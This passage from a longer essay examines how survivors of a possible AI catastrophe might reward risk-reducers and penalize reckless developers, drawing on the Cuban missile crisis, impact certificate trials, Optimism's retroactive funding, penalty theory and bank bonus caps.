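Historians have spent decades studying one catastrophe that didn't happen. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead of an air strike, and the Soviet government agreed to remove the missiles less than two weeks later. According to Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's advisers, the president later said that the odds of war had seemed to him at the time between one in three and even.

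Events could hardly have proved him wrong. Fischhoff likewise points out that the only estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s that we can definitely reject is 100%. Suppose an assessor thinks the risk in 1962 was equally likely to have been 1% or 40%. After learning that there was no war, she should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 62%.

Kennedy's figure also comes from memory. If he was like the people who tried to recall their predictions about Nixon, he would have remembered the odds of war as lower than they had seemed during the crisis, but he may have had reasons to make the danger sound dramatic. He secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the recordings are a better guide to what he and his advisers knew and argued, though they don't give a precise probability.

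Much of the evidence that emerged later made the Cuban missile crisis look more dangerous. About 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly four times the American intelligence estimate. In 1992, a Soviet general revealed that they had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. In 2002, the public learned of a Soviet submarine that American ships had harassed with practice depth charges. By one account, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him, though witnesses disagree about how close he came.

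Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the Pentagon during the crisis, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Paul Nitze, a senior official there, had put the chance of nuclear war at one in ten. After learning about the submarines and the short-range weapons, Ellsberg concluded that the danger at its worst had been greater than that. But that later conclusion doesn't show that Nitze misjudged the evidence he had in 1962.

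Under Collman's standard, the survivors would use the new facts only if Kennedy could have discovered or inferred them. He probably couldn't have known about the argument on the submarine. It is less clear whether he could have known about the short-range nuclear weapons, because during the crisis American planes photographed launchers that could fire either ordinary or nuclear rockets. A strict assessor might say he should have assumed the nuclear warheads were there.

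If the assessors used the true danger instead, the new facts would both add to Kennedy's credit and subtract from it. The short-range weapons make an invasion look worse, so he would deserve more credit for avoiding one. He would deserve less for the blockade, because it brought American ships into contact with the submarine.

The size of his reward would also depend on what he would otherwise have done. The probabilities below are invented, except for one in three and one in two, which are the ends of Kennedy's range. For simplicity, any war is assumed to end humanity.

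| Alternative to the blockade | Risk of war with the blockade | Risk of war with the alternative | Payment to Kennedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike | One in three | 50% | 0.25K |
| Air strike | 1% | 2% | about 0.01K |
| Leaving the missiles in place | One in three | 2% | −0.47K |

In the third row, Kennedy is a reckless gambler who got lucky. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued during the crisis that the missiles made little difference to the military balance. If he was right, leaving them alone might have been safer in the short term than a blockade. Defenders of the blockade can reply that accepting the missiles would have encouraged more dangerous confrontations later, but the survivors would have to estimate that risk too.

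Comparing Kennedy's options is easier than putting numbers on them. Historians could agree, as in the first two rows, that the blockade was safer than an air strike and still disagree by a factor of about 25 over how much Kennedy should receive.

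## What have attempts to pay for good works after the fact shown?

Survivors who wanted to reward someone like Kennedy could learn from a few small precedents. Since 2015, several groups have paid for good works after seeing how they turned out. Many of them used impact certificates, the tradable claims to credit after which one of Hubinger's options is named. The people designing markets in these certificates also noticed the problem with paying for results, and by 2022, a year before Collman raised his objection, they had proposed a remedy much like his.

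### How a certificate works

Christiano (2014), in *Certificates of impact*, suggested that people who do something good could issue a certificate for it. Only they could issue one, and each deed could have only one. They could keep the certificate, sell it, or divide it among the people who helped. Buyers would treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, and would pay as much as they would have spent to make it happen.

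In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives an example of a sale from start to finish. Someone has a plan to end malaria in Senegal for $1 million, but cannot persuade any charity to pay for it. She sells investors shares in a certificate for the plan for $1 million and uses the money to carry it out. The plan works, and a retroactive funder, meaning someone who pays for good works after they are done, decides that the result is worth $5 million and buys the shares for that amount. The investors make a profit of $4 million. If the plan had failed, they would have lost their $1 million and the funder would have paid nothing.

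The founder can also keep part of the certificate. In an example from Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, an investor offers $3,000 for shares in a project valued at $6,000, which gives him half of the certificate. If a funder later paid $10,000 for the whole certificate, the investor would get $5,000 and the owners of the other half would share the other $5,000.

The system appeals to funders because they no longer have to predict which projects will succeed. Suppose conferences cost $1,000 each and only one in five turns out to be useful. A charity that cannot tell in advance which ones will be useful has to spend $5,000 on grants for every useful conference. For the same money, it could wait and pay $5,000 for each success, and leave the predicting to investors.

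### Certificates for harmful projects

Christiano expected buyers to judge a deed in hindsight. This is harmless if the worst a project can do is waste money, but some projects can do much more damage. Alexander imagines that the malaria plan also has a 25% chance of giving people cancer, at a cost of $100 million.

| Result | Chance | Value to Senegal | Value of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
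| Malaria ends | 75% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Malaria ends, but the cure causes cancer | 25% | −$95 million | $0 |
| Average | | −$20 million | $3.75 million |

The plan does $20 million of harm on average, so no charity should support it. But investors can expect $3.75 million for their $1 million, because nobody can make them pay for the cancer.

The fullest account of this problem is by Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, which credits Ryan Carey as probably the first to point it out. If a project proves extremely harmful, its certificates are worth nothing, just as they would be if it had achieved nothing, so the market doesn't penalize the harm. A comment under their post describes a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates will be worth $1 million. The certificates are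 therefore worth $100,000 today, even if everybody agrees that the project should not go ahead.

Critics of the project can't make money by betting against the certificates, because $100,000 is the correct price for a 10% chance of $1 million. A company's share price usually falls when investors learn that its product is dangerous, partly because they expect lawsuits. But investors in these certificates have no reason to pay less, even if they know everything about the danger.

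Dawn (formerly Denis) Drescher, a member of the Impact Markets team, which was trying to build such a market, called this problem the distribution mismatch, because investors' possible profits and losses don't match the good and harm a project might do. Drescher also described an anthropic version, in which the possible harm is extinction. In that case, investors lose their money only in futures where they could not have spent it.

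This can greatly raise the price of a certificate. Suppose the project with the $1 million certificate will kill everyone if it fails. Extinction would make an investor's savings useless wherever he put them, and in every future where his savings are of use to him, the certificate is worth $1 million. If he would otherwise have saved the money, he might therefore pay almost $1 million for the certificate, or ten times what he would pay if failure were harmless. He is following Hubinger's advice to consider only the futures in which he survives.

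The investor would hesitate to buy the certificate if he thought that doing so made his own death more likely. But Drescher expected investors to reason that someone else would fund the project if they didn't. In a market with plenty of buyers, each of them might be right, like the ten people who release the same dangerous AI model. The company head cannot reason this way, because her launch clearly changes the odds.

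### Drescher's remedy

Drescher proposed that retroactive funders should estimate a project's value twice, once from what people could have expected before it began and once from what they know now, and use the lower figure. A project that was harmful in expectation at the start would earn nothing, however well it turned out. Drescher gives the example of a doctor who acted wrongly by curing a mild headache with a drug that had a 99% chance of being fatal, even though the patient survived.

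This rule is part of a longer definition, first called Attributed Impact and now the Impact Attribution Norm. It defines impact as the gains from moral trade, a compromise between people with different values that leaves each better off by their own standards. The interests of everyone affected count, including animals and people not yet born. An action has positive value only if it was "robustly positive in anticipation". Credit goes to whoever is responsible for the action by widely accepted standards, as an author is for a paper. The seller has to argue that the action meets the definition.

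When funders have to guess what absent parties would have agreed to, they should assume the parties would divide the gains from cooperation using a formula called the Kalai bargaining solution. Drescher chose it tentatively, partly because nobody's share shrinks when there is more to divide. Funders should also assume the parties accept a noncausal decision theory, under which people can have reasons to cooperate even with those they cannot influence.

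Under the norm, funders should also compare an action with a baseline that most people would consider ordinary, and ignore any alternative that the seller merely claims or can easily influence. Drescher worried that someone might otherwise attack computer networks regularly and then sell the credit for stopping. Most people never attack networks, so stopping would earn nothing. A company head who drove a safer rival out of business would likewise get no credit for being the only one left.

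But this baseline could also leave out the most important fact about her decision, that the rival had a 15% chance of saving the world. Drescher wanted funders to imagine an observer who knows nothing specific about the case, and such an observer might not know this. The survivors would need a baseline that includes such facts but that nobody can manipulate.

Drescher's rule and an expected-value reward both give the company head nothing, but under Drescher's rule an honest helper can expect to earn less the more the survivors find out about what saved them. The researcher who raises the chance of survival from 15% to 20% would get 0.25K under an expected-value reward in each of the 20 worlds out of 100 that survive. If the survivors can tell what saved them, Drescher's rule gives her 0.25K in the 5 worlds that her work saved and nothing in the other 15, where its value after the fact is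 zero, so her average reward is a quarter of what it should be. If they cannot tell, they will estimate a one in four chance that she made the difference in every surviving world, and she will get 0.25K in all of them.

A charity can reasonably accept this in return for not paying for failures. Survivors who want to encourage sensible attempts that may fail would do better to ignore the result, as Collman proposed.

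Drescher also considered sellers who falsely claim to have caused a lucky result. Someone could secretly build many impressive but useless machines, wait for a hurricane to turn away from the coast near one of them, and claim that the machine diverted it. Funders could prevent this by paying less for any certificate that the seller had not registered in advance.

### Would the remedy work?

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought that the market could not rely on Drescher's remedy, partly because the price of a certificate depends on the most generous funder. If 99 funders apply the rule correctly and one buys whatever turned out well, investors can sell everything to that one. Suppose a market has 100 funders, each with an independent 2% chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful project had been a good idea. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 87%, so a certificate that would have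 sold for $100,000 without the rule still sells for about $87,000. The rule would cut the price by nine-tenths only if each funder's chance of making the mistake were about one in a thousand.

Impact Markets replied that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already reward whatever they like, including instructions for growing viruses. The team also doubted that many investors would risk large sums in the hope that a careless funder might turn up. This is plausible while such markets are small, but it would be less reassuring if they grew and investors came to expect new funders every year. If survivors made a single decision together about rewards, they would mostly avoid the problem.

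Even a single careful funder can make mistakes, though, and investors gain when it judges a project too generously but don't lose when it judges one too harshly. A project's certificates are worth nothing whether the funder decides the project was a terrible risk or merely useless. The distribution mismatch therefore returns in a weaker form, because investors are now betting on how the funder will judge the original odds. Drescher accepted this, saying that safeguards might reduce the risk from 50% to 1% and then to 0.1%, but never to zero.

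Hindsight makes funders more likely to overpay. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt add that investors can predict this, so a certificate could be attractive long before anybody knows the result. Impact Markets answered that prize contests have the same weakness and don't routinely cause catastrophes. But most contests reward things like essays and inventions, which give people few opportunities to cause one, and Drescher admitted that all the harm might come from a single rare disaster. A better answer, which Drescher credits to Phil Trammell, is to open a prediction market on each project before it starts, so that a funder can later look up what traders expected.

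Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also feared that a simple rule, such as buying whatever impact you like, would spread more easily than Drescher's. Impact Markets replied that most people in effective altruism, the movement both sides came from, already judge actions by their expected consequences. The team offered a shorter version of Drescher's rule, which requires an action to seem morally good, positive-sum and non-risky before anyone takes it.

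The team's own experience supports the objection. When it launched a contest in 2022, it summed up its goal as "Pay for outcomes, not for promises" and covered Attributed Impact only under the heading "Other less important details". Drescher explained that few people read the long explanations and that a complicated announcement would have put people off. Later funders would also be tempted to simplify, and the ex ante part of the rule is the easiest to leave out.

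A further objection is that a project can start out sensible and become reckless later. Suppose investors own certificates in an AI safety organisation that is on course to achieve nothing. They have little left to lose, so they may want it to try something dangerous that has a small chance of spectacular success. The organisation was a good idea at the start and may look like one at the end, so a funder who checks only then will miss the gamble in between.

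The reply was that a certificate should cover one precisely described action. Drescher imagined an activist who sells the credit for handing out 1,000 vegan leaflets at a London station, realises that leaflets don't achieve much, and blows up a slaughterhouse instead. The certificate doesn't cover the bombing, so the certificate's owners gain nothing from it. This works for leaflets, but research and company strategy are much harder to describe in advance. A critic suggested using the lowest value that experts would have given the project at any time between the start and the sale, which would count a gamble's risks against it even if the description allowed the gamble. A funder would then need to work out what people could have known at many points in time.

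The remedy also takes away some of the original appeal of certificates. As Astral Codex Ten points out, certificates were supposed to let funders reward success without having to predict it. Under Drescher's rule, funders have to assess the risks. Alexander thought this might still be easier than predicting success, because a funder would only need to ask whether something could have gone badly wrong, but that may be the hardest question to answer about a new AI system.

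Ofer and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that launching impact markets would do more harm than good, at least until somebody found a robust way to avoid the problem. Readers suggested making sellers put up collateral or buy insurance against harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also noted that people who set up a market might later sell the credit for setting it up, which would give them the same one-sided incentive as everybody else, so they wanted that work to be funded only in advance.

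### What the trials paid for

The first trial, called the Impact Purchase, came soon after Christiano's proposal. In *Certificates of impact*, Christiano and Grace (2015) invited people to sell them credit for things they had already done. Sellers were to choose a price partly by considering how much they would accept to do something equally valuable again. The final round took place that December.

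Impact Markets ran its contest for Effective Altruism Forum posts written in May and June 2022. It planned to spend about $10,000, usually in purchases of at least $250. The contest had an explicit ex ante test, in which the value participants could have expected before writing a post would limit what it could earn. Drescher told participants about this limit, and each had to say what good and bad outcomes had seemed possible. After the criticism, Impact Markets kept the contest going but cancelled plans for another round in July. The test would probably have made little difference to most prizes, because an ordinary forum post has little chance of doing serious harm. But Ofer argued that some posts could spread dangerous information, and that writers cannot always predict which posts the judges will consider risky. He wanted to exclude posts about AI and biological risks, which Drescher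 thought would be unusually cautious.

The next year, Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets tried certificates for projects about forecasting, under rules that included no ex ante test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, they would spend three times what investors had paid or $20,000, whichever was lower, and divide it in proportion to how much they valued each project. If they valued one project at $70,000, another at $20,000 and a third at $10,000, the projects would get 70%, 20% and 10% of the money.

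Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that investors paid $33,220 for shares in 18 projects. Five judges assessed the projects about six months later, and the organizers offered the median of their valuations, $21,125 in total. Only one project would have made a profit at those prices. The organizers then decided to pay more for two others, which raised the total to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three.

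The most successful investor paid $300 for all the shares in a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. The teacher expected about 10 students and got 60, and the judges valued the project at $7,500. The investor received all of this because the teacher had kept no shares, although Alexander offered to cover some of the teacher's other expenses. A founder who sells the whole certificate in advance gives up any financial reason to do the work well. Survivors who want to influence the people taking the risks would have to be careful about letting those people sell their future rewards.

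Investors were not very good at predicting what the judges would like. They spent $8,000 subsidizing prediction markets that the judges thought added little to existing ones. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper, because its creator had valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Four put a low value on a project that used certificates to fund investigative journalism in India, while the fifth thought it was worth $50,000. The median valuation was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges had to predict its success, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander offered to wait and pay up to $10,000 if it succeeded. He rated the whole trial 4 out of 10. One of his partners said in Astral Codex Ten that he might have given it 6.

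A larger trial followed in 2024, for projects that had applied to Alexander's grants programme but not received a grant. It opened with 44 proposals, according to Astral Codex Ten, though about 140 applicants had been interested. Investors had to give any profits to charity. Manifund listed five possible retroactive funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival.

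The funders were to divide the grant they would have given in advance by the project's chance of success. If a fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 after a success. The survivors' formula similarly divides by the chance of survival. Taken literally, the funders' rule also includes an ex ante test. If a fund would have given a project nothing in advance because it seemed too dangerous, it would also pay nothing after a success.

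The funders might not have applied the rule so strictly. In a discussion under Manifund's announcement, one participant imagined a project that costs $10. A funder thinks it has a 1% chance of producing $100 of value, so its expected value is $1 and the funder refuses to support it. An investor who knows better pays for it, and it succeeds. Taken literally, the rule would give the investor nothing, but the participant thought the funder should ask what it would have paid if it had known the project would succeed.

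That would reward the investor for knowing more than the funder, which is the main reason for involving investors. It would also reward an investor who had simply gambled. To tell an informed investor from a gambler, the funder would have to look at the evidence the investor had before the project began, as Collman's standard also requires.

The funders were due to award their prizes in 2025, according to Manifund. Interest in the idea seems to have faded since. *What happened to impact markets*, an account by one of Manifund's organizers, describes a proposed session on the subject at a conference about the world after advanced AI. Nobody signed up for it, although Christiano and Alexander were among the conference's speakers.

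Optimism, a network for making cheaper transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, has run by far the longest series of retroactive payments. It uses its own currency, OP, to pay people who have contributed to its success. Optimism pays after the fact because, it says, people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. In the second round, 69 voters divided 10 million OP among 195 projects and people, according to FAUN.dev's *RetroPGF Round 2 Results*. The third round had a budget of 30 million OP. In the fifth, Cervone reports, 79 of about 130 applicants shared 8 million OP.

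By the seventh season, in 2025, voters chose between formulas instead of judging each project themselves. According to cerv1.eth's *Retro Funding S7*, the part of the scheme for applications was meant to reward use of the network, growth in the money people kept there, and support for connections between related networks. These are all results, so a risky application that happened to become popular would score as well as a safe one.

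Some evidence suggests that people change what they do when they expect such rewards. More than 50 projects made their code public to apply for the fourth round, according to Cervone, who wondered whether they would keep working in public or only wanted to qualify. This supports Hubinger's premise that expected rewards affect conduct, though the projects only had to change a setting on a website. It is less clear whether the payments led to more useful work. Activity rose on most of the projects that received them, but Cervone found the effect of the money difficult to isolate because activity was also rising on similar networks.

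Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) reports that Optimism paused its retroactive rewards programme after the seventh season and began no new missions. Voters had approved another mission of up to 1.35 million OP in July 2025, according to the Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025). By August 2026 Optimism had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of the 859 million set aside for retroactive rewards, and it expected to release none in the year to April 2027. The rest remains available for future rewards, but anyone who had started work hoping to be paid by now would have been disappointed.

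## Do rewards need penalties or a ceiling?

The owners of a certificate for a harmful project can lose only what they paid for it, because its price cannot fall below zero. Collman described a similar problem in 2023 and argued that ideal incentives need punishments as well as rewards. If a scheme paid people for helping but only withheld payment from those who did harm, he thought, people would aim for the largest effect they could have without worrying much about whether it was good or bad.

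### A floor of zero

If the assessors judge perfectly, this worry doesn't apply to an expected-value reward, because a harmful act earns no more than doing nothing. A floor of zero works less well if the assessors make mistakes. Suppose an act has an expected social value of −10, and the assessors are equally likely to judge it at +10 or −30. If they charge people as well as paying them, the person responsible can expect −10, which matches the act's expected value. With a floor of zero, she gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so she can expect to earn 5 for doing harm.

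| True value of the act | Possible judgments | Average pay with penalties | Average pay with a floor of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | +10 or −30 | −10 | 5 |
| 0 | +20 or −20 | 0 | 10 |
| +10 | +30 or −10 | 10 | 15 |
| −100 | +100 or −300 | −100 | 50 |

The last row shows the same harmful project at ten times the size, with errors ten times as large. Both averages are also ten times as large, so a person protected by the floor would prefer the bigger project, as Collman feared. She would even prefer it to a good project worth 40 that the assessors could judge exactly.

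But she would still give some weight to whether a project helps or harms. If two projects are equally hard to judge, the one worth +10 still pays more than the one worth −10, though the floor cuts the difference in pay from 20 to 10. The floor mostly rewards people for choosing projects that are hard to judge, including useless ones.

The floor causes this problem only when assessors judge a harmful project to be beneficial. If their estimates were never off by more than 10, the project worth −10 would earn nothing. But they are especially likely to make this mistake about a gamble that succeeded, because they know the outcome.

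The company head's launch lowers humanity's chance of survival from 15% to 10%, for which the payment formula gives −0.5K. Suppose the survivors are equally likely to estimate her system's chance of working at 20% or at about 6.7%. The formula then gives 0.25K or −1.25K, which still averages −0.5K. With a floor of zero, she has a 10% chance of surviving and, if she does, a 50% chance of receiving 0.25K, so her expected reward is 0.0125K. This outweighs her lost chance of survival only if K is more than four times s, the value of ordinary survival to her. Estimation errors of this size are therefore harmless if the rewards are moderate.

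If assessors knew how large their errors could be, they could also fix the problem without punishing anyone. In the table's first three rows, they could ignore the first 20 units of judged value and pay double for the rest. The act worth −10 would then earn nothing, and the act worth +10 would earn 20 half the time, which is 10 on average. The average reward would be exactly right for acts worth up to 40. For the project in the last row, assessors would have to ignore the first 200 units, and no fixed cutoff would be enough if their errors were occasionally enormous.

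### How severe would the penalties have to be?

Collman wrote that if correct incentives were the only aim, he couldn't see how to avoid giving people who had been reckless with advanced AI some chance of "hell" after it arrived. He thought any kinder approach would either encourage people to seek huge effects that could be good or bad, or fail to encourage great sacrifices. But he didn't say that incentives should be the only aim, and he went on to consider one of the kinder approaches.

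Whether the incentives require anything so severe depends on how often the survivors would recognize recklessness. Suppose the company head expects admirers to give her glory worth as much as ordinary survival if her system works, whatever the assessors decide. Launching is then worth 0.10 × 2s = 0.20s, and standing aside is worth 0.15s. If the survivors always recognize a reckless launch, a penalty of slightly more than 0.5s will make her stand aside, even though it would still leave her better off than an ordinary survivor if she launched and the system worked.

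If the survivors recognize recklessness only one time in four, the penalty has to be about 2s, which would make her life no better to her than death. If they recognize it one time in ten, the penalty has to be about 5s, and only a life much worse than death would deter her. The low chance that her system works doesn't increase the penalty needed, because she can enjoy the glory only in futures where the survivors can also penalize her. In this example, Collman's hell is necessary only if the survivors usually fail to recognize recklessness.

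Penalties have to grow as they become rarer, as in the multiplier principle that lawyers use. The argument that society can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Polinsky and Shavell (2005) explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that, if people don't mind risk, this argument leads to a fine that takes everything an offender owns. In their example, double parking calls for an average penalty of $10 and drivers own $10,000 each, so the cheapest policy is to catch one offender in a thousand and take all $10,000.

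*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes an even more extreme result from the economist James Mirrlees. An employer can see only a worker's output, which depends on effort and on luck that follows a bell curve. Suppose hard work raises average output from 0 to 1, and luck has a standard deviation of 1. Output below −2 is about 17 times as likely from a lazy worker as from a diligent one. Output below −5 is about 290 times as likely, though even a lazy worker produces so little only once in 3.5 million attempts.

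The employer can therefore pay a fixed wage and punish only disastrous output. By lowering the threshold and making the punishment harsher, she can get as close as she likes to the ideal arrangement, in which workers try hard and bear almost no risk. The proof requires that punishments can be as harsh as necessary. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and adds that such a scheme performs poorly when workers learn something about their luck before deciding how hard to work. The scheme also wouldn't work for the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to punish.

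### Why the law stops short

Real penalties are usually far below these extremes, partly because the people imposing them make mistakes. Suppose the survivors excuse 20% of reckless people and penalize 10% of careful ones. Recklessness then raises a person's chance of a penalty by only 70 percentage points, so both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. Raising the penalty by 43% would make up for this, but careful people would also have more to fear. Polinsky and Shavell show that if people dislike risk, this can justify much lower penalties, because careful people often far outnumber reckless ones.

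According to *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017), errors weaken rewards and penalties by the same proportion. But rewards attract people to an activity, while penalties drive them away from it. The programmer who gives up $50,000 to work on safety would need about $333,000 from the survivors to make up for it. Suppose she values her life at $10 million, and there is a 1% chance that the survivors will wrongly judge her reckless and impose a punishment as bad to her as losing ten lives. She would then need another $1 million, making the required reward about four times as large.

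The punishment would also discourage the wrong people. A conscientious programmer will worry that she has overlooked something, while an overconfident company head will expect the assessors to agree that her system was safe.

Penalties also need to be in proportion to the harm. If kidnappers face the same sentence as murderers, a kidnapper has less reason to spare the victim. Likewise, if the survivors imposed hell on everyone who took an unjustified risk with AI, someone who had already taken a small risk would face no extra penalty for taking a large one. People's sense of fairness limits penalties too. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that even a $100 fine for double parking might seem unfair. If $100 is the most people will accept, the police have to catch one offender in ten to impose an average penalty of $10. Since there is also a limit to how harshly the survivors can decently punish,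 they may have to investigate more thoroughly.

Penalties can also be abused. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that a reward is gone once somebody earns it, but a threat can be reused if people obey. They imagine a dictator with a single bullet who enslaves the world by threatening one person at a time. Threats can therefore take few resources, which is a good reason not to build the means of inflicting hell, since the wrong person might inherit them.

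None of this rules out moderate penalties. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest argue that rewards suit tasks most people couldn't do without unreasonable effort or expense, such as composing good music, while penalties suit rules that nearly everyone can obey. Finding a way to make AI safe is like composing, while not launching a dangerous system is more like obeying a rule. So there is a case for rewarding a few exceptional helpers and penalizing the few people reckless enough to endanger everyone.

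### Taking away a share instead

Leake objected to severe penalties on principle. She drew on *planecrash*, a work of online fiction that TV Tropes credits mainly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and Lintamande. One position in the passage she quoted is that people should never try to work out how to make someone's life as bad as possible by that person's own standards. If everyone followed this, more of what happens would be what somebody wants, and less would be what somebody hates. Leake's own rule would therefore reduce a destructive person's share of influence towards zero but never below it.

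If people can lose a share they already hold, some penalties are possible without hell. In the earlier example of an act worth −10, a person with a share worth 10 would gain 10 if the assessors judged her too generously and lose 10 if they judged her too harshly, so her expected gain would be zero. If she had 30 to lose, the floor would make no difference and her expected gain would be the correct −10. But for the project ten times as large, she would need a share of 100 to remove the temptation and 300 to restore the full penalty. She is therefore judgment-proof again whenever a project is so large that her share can't cover the full penalty.

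Losing a share may hurt more than these figures suggest. In Jones's 7 − 1/c formula, halving an ordinary person's consumption lowers the value of a year from 6 to 5, while unlimited wealth could raise it only to 7. An even chance of losing half her consumption would therefore cancel out an even chance of unlimited wealth. This holds however rich ordinary survivors are. A fairly mild penalty could therefore deter someone who mainly wants wealth, and only someone with much larger ambitions would need a harsher one.

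### Collman's ceiling

Collman's gentler suggestion was to cap each person's reward at a fairly low level. Someone among the most helpful 1% of people might then get about as much as someone who saved the world. He thought this would make hell less necessary and give overconfident people less reason to pursue grand schemes, but he still expected particularly selfish people to gamble.

The ceiling reduces the incentive to make projects larger. If nobody can earn more than 10 or less than zero, the harmful project worth −10 and its larger version worth −100 both earn 5 on average. A project that is clearly worth 10 earns 10, so it pays better than either. Assessors can still mistake harm for help, but the ceiling limits what anyone can gain from the mistake.

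The ceiling is the maximum value of W, the extra worth of a saviour's reward, for someone who would otherwise be an ordinary survivor. The threshold for W/s therefore gives the highest ceiling that would stop a selfish person from gambling, even if the survivors paid only for results.

| Effect of the gamble on the chance of survival | Highest ceiling that stops it |
|---|---|
| Lowers it from 15% to 10% | 0.5s |
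| Lowers it from 95% to 90% | about 0.056s |
| Lowers it from 95% to 94% | about 0.011s |

A ceiling limits the damage from gambles, but no ceiling above zero stops them all, and the one in the last row still allows 80 million expected deaths. With a ceiling worth 5% of s, a selfish person who estimates the odds correctly will never give up more than about one-twentieth of humanity's chance of survival. If 20 people each gave up that much, one after another, humanity would lose more than 60% of its chance. Better judgment by the survivors allows a higher ceiling. If they would wrongly reward a reckless launch only one time in ten, each ceiling in the table could be ten times as high.

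The ceiling works best for people who have already reached it. If the company head had earned the maximum through careful safety work, she would receive the same amount whether she or her rival saved the world. Launching would only make her less likely to live to collect it. Collman's ceiling would put many people in this position, since 1% of humanity is 80 million. The reward would then resemble an equal bonus for every survivor, except that people would have to do something useful to get it.

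### What happened when regulators capped bonuses

The closest precedent for such a ceiling comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union capped bankers' bonuses at the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval, according to City AM's *Bank of England paper says banker bonus cap can reduce excessive risk-taking*.

Experiments suggest that limits of this kind can work. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, found that people took more risk when their bonus rose in proportion to investment returns but never fell below zero. Capping the bonus reduced this risk-taking, and so did a malus, a penalty for losses. Both reduced risk-taking less when people had to reach a high target to get any bonus.

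Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran a second experiment with 253 participants, who took greater risks when their bonus depended on doing better than their peers. The cap and the malus were then much less effective. The same could happen in a race between AI companies, where being first may matter more than any payment from the survivors. But participants took less risk when they could get a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. Nobody could collect a bonus after extinction, so there is some reason to expect more caution from the company head than from a banker.

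The cap's effect in real banks is less clear. Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023) reports that no study had clearly identified its effect on the risks that individual bankers took. Banks appear to have raised the fixed pay of people whose bonuses reached the limit, so their total pay grew about as fast as their colleagues' did. Critics of the cap had predicted this and saw it as a fault. For survivors, moving resources from a saviour's reward to ordinary survivors would be an advantage, because s would rise as W fell.

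### What a ceiling would cost

Another argument for modest rewards is that strong incentives draw people's attention to whatever is easiest to measure. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, which pressed its branch managers to sell more products to each customer. Some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. He also suggests that BP's pressure for successful oil exploration probably contributed to its spill in the Gulf of Mexico, because success is easier to measure than safety. In his model, an employer who cannot measure quality at all may do best to offer no bonus for quantity either. Survivors would have a similar reason to keep rewards low, because they could see who had succeeded much more easily than who had been careful.

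But a low ceiling cannot repay a large sacrifice. Suppose a person values her life at $10 million and the ceiling is 5% of that, or $500,000. If humanity has a 15% chance of survival, a reward at the ceiling is worth $75,000 to her in advance. That is enough for the programmer who gives up $50,000, but not for a founder who would have to give up $1 million to close a dangerous company. The founder would need about $6.7 million from the survivors. People who have reached the ceiling also have no financial reason to help more.

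How much a ceiling matters depends on how people value wealth. Under Jones's formula, 7 − 1/c, the survivors could offer at most a 50% increase in consumption without tempting the company head to lower the odds from 95% to 90%. That increase is worth a third as much as unlimited wealth, so the ceiling would remove two-thirds of the incentive the survivors could otherwise provide. It would remove more if people valued great fortunes more highly than the formula implies. Some people would make great sacrifices without any reward, though, and a ceiling would not discourage them.

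The survivors could reduce the ceiling's drawbacks by repaying sacrifices separately and applying the ceiling only to what people gain beyond that. The programmer would get her $333,000 and the founder her $6.7 million, plus a modest reward each. The company head would get no repayment, because she gave up nothing to launch. Some people would exaggerate what they had lost, and others would sincerely sacrifice everything for a disastrous plan, so the assessors would still have to decide whether each sacrifice had been a good idea at the time.

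## Can rewards and charges be settled before the outcome is known?

The programmer who gives up $50,000 to work on safety needs $333,000 from the survivors because she has only a 15% chance of living to collect it. If somebody paid her today, $50,000 would be enough. Nobody can pay or collect money after an extinction, but while everyone is still alive, people can pay those who lower the risk and charge those who raise it.

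### Grants

An ordinary grant is the simplest expected-value reward. A funder judges a project on what people know now, pays for it, and doesn't ask for the money back if it fails. Hindsight cannot mislead the funder, because nobody knows the result yet. For a researcher who would raise humanity's chance of survival from 15% to 20%, a grant worth 0.05K is as good as a promise that the survivors will pay her 0.25K. She can also spend the grant on the work.

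A funder who pays in advance has less information, though. Suppose Carla's method would raise the chance of survival from 15% to 20% and Dina's would do nothing. Each woman knows how well her own method works, but the funder can't tell them apart, so the best it can do is offer each a grant worth 0.025K. Survivors with years to study the women's notes might see the difference, and would then pay Carla 0.25K and Dina nothing. With a 20% chance of survival, a promise of that payment is worth 0.05K to Carla in advance, twice as much as the grant, and Dina has no reason to apply.

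The funder also has to trust Carla to do the work. It can hold back part of the money until she finishes, and nobody needs to know by then whether humanity will survive. But today's funders probably have far less to give than the survivors would.

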